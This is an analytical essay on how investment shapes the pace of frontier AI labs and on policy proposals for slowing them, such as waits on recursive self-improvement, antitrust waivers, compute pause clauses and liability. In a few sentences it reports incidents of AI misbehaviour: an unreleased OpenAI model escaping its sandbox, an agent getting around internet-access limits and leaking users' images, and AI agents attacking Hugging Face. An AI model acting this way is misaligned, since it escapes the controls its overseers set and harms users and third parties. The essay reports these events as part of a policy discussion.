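Google's pace changed sharply this year, although its money still came from the same businesses. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. That month, SemiAnalysis declared in *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab, citing staff departures and poor allocation of computing capacity.

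By 30 September, Google had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Google's new model 53 points on an index of overall performance, the same as Astra and 23 points more than Google's previous model of that class. But FutureSearch noted that Argon ranked ninth among individual models on its general release in October, and expects a Gemini model to take first place only around November 2027.

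Comments from Google's staff suggest that the company was still trying to compete during its slow months, rather than slowing down by choice. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had failed to make coding a priority. One had been working 60-hour weeks and said that people pushed themselves hard "because it is a race". The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Actual Reason Why Google “Fell Out” of the AI Race* speculated that Google was no longer fully competing with OpenAI and Anthropic. Turing Post replied that this account had the evidence "upside down", and the engineers' comments fit that reply better.

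Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reported that Google then planned to release new models and updates almost monthly to counter its rivals' rapid releases. Kavukcuoglu called staying at the frontier "Priority Zero" and said reaching AGI first remained Google's "North Star". Some of his researchers had put the SemiAnalysis verdict on their desks as motivation, which suggests pride can also make people hurry.

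A lab can therefore race without selling shares on the promise of AGI. But Google may be racing partly because investors funded its rivals. Suppose each lab would release two models a year without AGI-premised capital. Investors then fund OpenAI and Anthropic, which release four each, and Google releases four to keep up. Comparing the three labs would show no difference, even though the money had doubled the pace of all three.

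Rivals' valuations also affected Google's ability to keep its staff. In one week in June, it lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Employees told Nolan that some engineers were hurrying to join labs before they went public, hoping to get rich from their shares. Google offered some staff large bonuses to stay. Falling behind may have hurt Google more because its rivals could offer shares that might still rise a great deal.

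Falling behind would still hurt Google less than OpenAI or Anthropic. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning with the best models was "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without them. Google went more than seven months without releasing a large model and kept its income from search and cloud computing. OpenAI might have struggled to raise money after a gap that long. The comparison therefore gives some support to the claim that these valuations make it hard for labs to stop, but less to the claim that they are the reason labs want to go fast.

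Google's recovery is also further evidence that a lead of a few months is not yet decisive.

Google is also exposed to the AGI premise. Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, described the industry's capital spending as essentially a bet on recursive self-improvement, according to Sina Finance's *Google DeepMind executive* (2026). Google's shareholders may be paying for part of that bet. Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, also earn money from supplying Anthropic, so Google and xAI are poor examples of labs outside the AGI investment boom.

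### Whether money or capability came first

Large investments have sometimes come before improvements in the models, as expected if capital speeds up the race, and sometimes after them, as expected if investors merely reward progress.

| Money | Capability | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft invests $1 billion in OpenAI, July 2019 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, mid-2020 | Money |
| Microsoft reportedly invests $10 billion in OpenAI, January 2023 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4, August 2022 | Capability |
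| Anthropic raises $65 billion, May 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos, April 2026 | Capability |
| Google's parent company more than doubles capital spending for 2026 | Google presents Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Money |
| Safe Superintelligence raises $8 billion, 2024 to 2026 | No model released | Money, so far |

These cases look like a cycle in which investors pay for a promising lab's next model, and a good model attracts more money. OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 calculations to train GPT-3. The research group Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, more than 60 times as many. OpenAI could not have paid for that growth from its sales at the time.

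Anthropic's May funding round came after its Mythos model had found thousands of unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and browser. That advance could explain the round, but so could Anthropic's fast-growing sales.

Some investors are funding self-improving AI before anyone has achieved it. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue this. Another start-up, Discovery Loop, plans to use its automated research system on its own AI designs first, with computing power from Google.

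*Google DeepMind After the Merger* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had capital spending of $91.4 billion in 2025 and first planned $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026. Alphabet raised the plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion this summer. Google began pretraining Gemini 4 in late July, probably on machines paid for much earlier, so the timing doesn't show that the larger budget sped up the model. The spending also covers data centres for search and cloud customers, and nobody outside Google knows how much went to Gemini.

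Research at Anthropic gives a better idea of what the money buys. METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half. He argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more computing capacity for their experiments, and that this extra capacity explains some of the acceleration.

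He illustrates this with a simple equation from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and AI, and compute means the computing capacity available for research. Doubling labour alone speeds progress by 46%, because 2^0.55 is about 1.46. Doubling both labour and compute speeds it by 100%. AI that does more research therefore makes extra compute more valuable, which gives the lab another reason to raise money.

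*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O’Shei, 2026) makes a similar point about the time experiments take. It notes that Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, while METR found that the company's overall progress had only doubled. By Greenblatt's equation, a twelvefold gain in labour should almost quadruple progress even with no extra compute. Either the staff overestimated their gain or the equation understates how much researchers depend on machines. If the equation understates it, cutting off capital would slow a lab even if AI did most of its research.

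### Google's two explanations for its progress

Google has given different accounts of what made its models better. In October, Google DeepMind's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Google attributed Argon's above-trend performance mainly to more computing capacity and organisational investment.

In an interview published on 29 November, Kavukcuoglu instead called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, a much lower standard than AI running the whole process. Under this definition, the two accounts are partly compatible. AI wrote more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code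 changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

Kavukcuoglu also said that AI agents now control some of the computing capacity for Gemini research and run their own experiments, though Google has not automated the full cycle. Google has measured only modest gains. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini to search for better algorithms, freed about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity and cut the training time of some Gemini models by about 1%. Savings of that size are valuable to a company spending billions, but they cannot explain most of a 23-point gain.

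Google had a reason to prefer each account at the time. A safety report that found a large acceleration would invite questions about whether Google could control it, while an interview is a chance to impress investors and recruits. The October account is more convincing for Argon because Google based it on a detailed assessment. Kavukcuoglu also spoke after three more Gemini 4 models had come out, and AI may have contributed more to those than to Argon.

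If the October account is right, Google funded much of its recovery with money from its existing businesses. That money made the lab faster, but it did not have to come from people betting on which company would reach AGI first.

### What happened when AI shares fell

A loss of funding would be a stronger test. AI shares fell sharply at times in October and November 2026, and Reuters described a "turbulent stretch" that began before Anthropic's listing and continued after it. On the morning of 24 November, shares were down 9% at Anthropic, 7% at Nvidia, and 8% at both CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing capacity (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*). Market reports linked that day's fall to worries about interest rates and sanctions on Iran, so investors had not necessarily become less hopeful about AGI.

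No leading lab appears to have cut training, spending or releases because of the falls. Google released its fourth Gemini 4 model on 18 November, and Alphabet still planned to spend about $205 billion this year. Anthropic delayed a training run, but gave security and alignment as its reasons. OpenAI had scaled back its computing plans, but well before the autumn.

The investment firm Bridgewater (2025) predicted this a year ago, arguing that AI companies would spend whatever it took to keep up and that stock market corrections would not change the pressure on them. A few weeks of falling prices are only a mild test of that prediction, because lower share prices would matter much more if they lasted until a lab had to raise money again.

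OpenAI would probably face that test first because of its losses. If it slowed down for lack of money while Google kept its pace, that would show that OpenAI's speed had depended on investors. It would not test the critics' other claim, that labs take risks to protect their valuations. A lab short of money might take more risks, for example by cutting tests to release a model sooner.

If Google slowed down too, the cause would be harder to identify. Companies such as CoreWeave borrow to build data centres for several labs, and a long fall in their share prices could leave all their customers waiting for capacity. Google might also slow down because OpenAI was no longer close behind.

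## Proposals to let labs slow down without losing funding

A lab can slow down with less financial harm if its rivals do too, or if its owners and suppliers lose less from the delay. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both favour common industry standards. Other proposals would change investors' returns, compute contracts or liability law so that a lab could better afford to wait on its own.

### A wait before new models build their successors

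In November, Amodei proposed a legal "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A lab with a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to build later ones, and a government agency could make the wait much longer. The wait covers research, so the lab could apparently still sell the model in the meantime and keep its revenue. Its odds of being first would barely change because its rivals would have to wait too.

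During the wait, researchers would have to use an older model to write code and run experiments. Lifland estimates that a 60- to 90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are medians from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty.

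*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own, for each model that "advances the frontier". Lifland expects that continuing this would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively.

A long delay shared by all labs could cost a lab's owners less than a short delay by their lab alone. In the earlier example, a lab that fell four weeks behind its rivals would lose about $39 billion in value. If all four labs instead reached AGI 3.5 to 5 months later, each would keep its 25% chance of winning, and the later payoff would cost its owners $19 billion to $27 billion at 10% interest.

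The rule would be hard to enforce. A lab could split one large improvement into several small ones and argue that none was "significantly" more capable. Inspectors would need to see which models the lab's researchers and automated agents were using. The rule would also have to stop rivals from buying access to the new model and using it to build their own.

### Limits tied to safety

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or deployment when safety has not kept up with capability. A lab would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outside testers would check the assessment. This would weaken the link between valuation and speed because a lab could not get ahead by skipping the assessment.

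The outcome would depend on how regulators judged the evidence. Lifland supports giving the government this power, but thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed decisions. He prefers a cap on the computing capacity that labs may use for AI research. Regulators can measure computing capacity more easily than safety. However, a cap would slow both careful and careless research, and would gradually become less effective as algorithms improved.

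Altman backed Amodei's call for pacing in September. He accepted that pacing would have downsides but said it was worth doing to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). He also said OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe, before training runs likely to increase capability significantly (Constantin).

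Karpf reported that Elon Musk also responded favourably. But after signing an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause, Musk announced xAI that July. In June, Scientific American quoted a sceptic saying Musk "would never slow down".

OpenAI has endorsed the idea and acted on it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, OpenAI also cited early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might cross its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI launched Astra within about four weeks, so the pause did not keep its best model off the market for long.

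The company later disclosed that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable model in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车* (2026) reported that this followed several security incidents, including one in which an AI agent got around limits on its internet access and leaked users' images. These pauses show that a lab with large losses can stop some training without a new law, but they are weak evidence of whether it would do so before anything had gone wrong.

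Altman and Brockman proposed capability limits on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits would rise as labs became more confident in their safeguards. One possible measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between labs and misses some of the gains from training models to reason. A lab could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became much more capable. The proposal also leaves out who would enforce the limits.

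### Why labs may not be able to agree among themselves

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors agree to limit what they produce, courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without weighing its benefits. Two labs that agreed not to train new models until a set date could be accused of making such an agreement, because customers would have to wait longer for better products.

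A good motive might not protect labs from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that the law does not let competitors decide that competition is harmful. In 1969 the government settled a case accusing carmakers of agreeing to delay pollution controls. A pact to delay AI would have a better purpose, but competitors would still be agreeing to hold back a product.

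Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He asked for a waiver, which could take several forms:

- Congress could exempt agreements on AI safety from competition law. This would give the labs the most protection.
- The Justice Department could state that it did not intend to challenge a particular agreement. Private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses.
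- The president could use the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government supervises. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies.

European competition law could still apply to an agreement that affected customers in Europe. An exemption would also need narrow terms and close supervision, since executives who met to discuss training dates could easily discuss prices.

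Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation". He is right about safety cases, which each lab can write by itself. But a lab that acts alone also takes on the competitive disadvantage alone. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September he discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Such coordination would be much riskier legally. Labs may legally join in asking Congress for a law, and they would not need an agreement if it imposed the same wait on all of them.

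### The White House accord

At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, hire independent auditors, and have a board committee review the results. These measures might reveal a reason to slow down, but none requires a lab to do so.

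The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball found no enforcement mechanism (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A lab that publicly claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might face a deception claim, but a lab that openly withdrew probably would not.

Trump still opposes federal legislation. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* reports that the accord leaves room for such legislation. Lotz reports that calls in Washington for new restrictions are growing.

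### Changing what owners gain or lose

Without a common rule, a lab's owners will accept a delay only if it makes a disaster much less likely. The table uses the earlier example of a six-week delay, in which a disaster after the lab wins would destroy both the prize and the lab's existing $700 billion business. The risk of disaster starts at 10%. A higher figure in the second column means owners would accept the delay for a smaller improvement in safety.

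| Change | Risk must fall from 10% to |
|---|---|
| None: one lab waits alone | 3.7% |
| The winner gives 30% of the prize to the public | 4.2% |
| The winner keeps half the prize and its three rivals split the rest | 6.9% |
| Owners must pay another $3 trillion after a disaster | 7.0% |
| All four labs wait together | 9.2% |

The second row resembles the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. A company would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a substantial fraction of the world's economic output. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so with a threshold of 1%, a lab would owe nothing unless its annual profits exceeded $1.2 trillion.

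The clause does little to encourage caution because it shrinks the prize without giving the loser anything. A lab that falls behind still misses out on the share the winner keeps. The clause would also hurt fundraising. Giving away 30% of the prize would reduce the AGI-premised part of the example lab's value from $700 billion to $490 billion, so a lab that signed alone would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same money. If every lab signed, investors could not avoid the clause by switching to a rival.

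No leading lab appears to have adopted the Windfall Clause. OpenAI had a similar cap on investors' returns but abandoned it. A lasting clause would need an outside body with the right to enforce it, since founders with a majority of votes might otherwise repeal it just as windfall profits became likely.

Sharing the winner's gains with rivals works better because it makes second place worth more. Labs could do this by owning shares in one another or promising to license the winning system cheaply. But a lab that expects to share in a rival's success has less reason to compete on price, so competition authorities would probably object.

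### Compute contracts with a pause clause

A supplier could let a lab defer some of its payments while the lab paused for safety. This would make pausing easier, even if the lab's investors still wanted speed. Anthropic's commitments average $5.9 billion a month over the first year. Deferring half of that for six months would temporarily leave it with $17.7 billion more in cash and, at 9% interest, cost about $1.6 billion a year.

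Anthropic has enough cash to manage a pause of that length without deferring payments. OpenAI would benefit more, because it loses about $3.7 billion a month, based on its third-quarter figures. Deferring $2 billion a month would cut its cash use by more than half. But suppliers would be less willing to offer such terms to a lab that might never catch up on its payments.

The clause would need a trigger that the lab did not control, such as an independent evaluator's finding that a model had crossed a danger threshold. Otherwise a lab with weak sales could call its cash shortage a safety pause. The clause would also need to limit what the supplier did with the idle machines, since renting them to a rival for frontier training would defeat the purpose. The supplier would want compensation for that limit, and its own lenders would still expect to be paid.

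Investors could offer similar relief. Google, for example, could exclude the months of a safety pause from the revenue targets attached to its promised funding. No lab has announced a pause clause of either kind, though Anthropic redacted large parts of the contracts it filed. Anthropic can pay for some chips with notes, which shows that suppliers will accept deferred payment, but it has this right whether or not it pauses for safety.

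A lab with customers waiting could also slow its training and sell them some of the computing capacity this freed, without renegotiating any contract. Siddiqui reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September because it was short of computing capacity.

### Making owners pay for harm

Courts are already hearing claims that would make a lab's owners pay for more of the harm it causes. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action because its AI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face this summer. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is responsible even though the agents acted on their own.

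In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety regulations. Under that standard, a lab might avoid paying damages by showing that it was as careful as its competitors. Strict liability would remove that defense, because it requires a company to pay even if it took reasonable care. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but not enough on its own.

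A company worth $1.4 trillion that did $30 trillion of damage would leave at least $28.6 trillion unpaid. To deal with this gap, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages, while the company can still pay, for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. If there were 1,000 such accidents for every catastrophe, the extra damages for each would need to be about $29 billion to cover the gap. This would not work if the first serious accident were the catastrophe, because there would be no earlier accident for which courts could have awarded extra damages.

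Lawmakers could also make shareholders pay what the company could not, in proportion to their holdings. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed this for all companies in 1991, and California had a similar rule for corporate debts until 1931. Under the table's $3 trillion charge, someone who owned 1% of the lab would owe $30 billion. Few could pay that much, and many would refuse to invest, so this proposal would encourage caution partly by cutting off funding.

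### Who sets the pace, and who benefits

Karpf thinks labs should not set their own pace. He warns that evaluators who work inside Anthropic for much lower pay than its employees will eventually want jobs there. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, can do their work because the government requires banks to admit them and can punish banks that break the rules. Karpf compares voluntary evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to restrain its client Enron.

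Karpf's objection applies most strongly to the accord and to Anthropic's 14-day trial, which Anthropic can end at any time. In November, two months after Karpf wrote, Amodei asked for mandatory evaluators and government powers to block models, which partly addresses that objection. Karpf would probably still object to a chief executive designing the rules for his own industry, and he says Amodei favours rules that give Anthropic an advantage.

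Rules can protect leading labs even if nobody intends them to. If testing cost $50 million a year, it would take less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue but 5% of a start-up's $1 billion in funds. With fewer challengers, the leaders might then be worth more to investors. Exempting labs far from the frontier would reduce this problem. A waiting period that applied only to models that advanced the frontier could even help followers, who would keep working at full speed while the leaders waited.

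That would be less welcome if the followers were in China. Lifland thinks safety requires a slowdown far longer than the American lead, so he considers domestic rules insufficient without an agreement with China. Amodei backs three bills that would tighten export controls on chips to give American labs more time. The controls might lengthen the lead, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate.

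An agreement to slow down has some support inside the labs. Fist and Khan report in *Should We Pace AI Self Improvement* that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier labs signed a letter asking the government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI research. According to Amodei, the United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each side learn of an accident quickly, but an agreement to slow down would also require each to check what the other was training.
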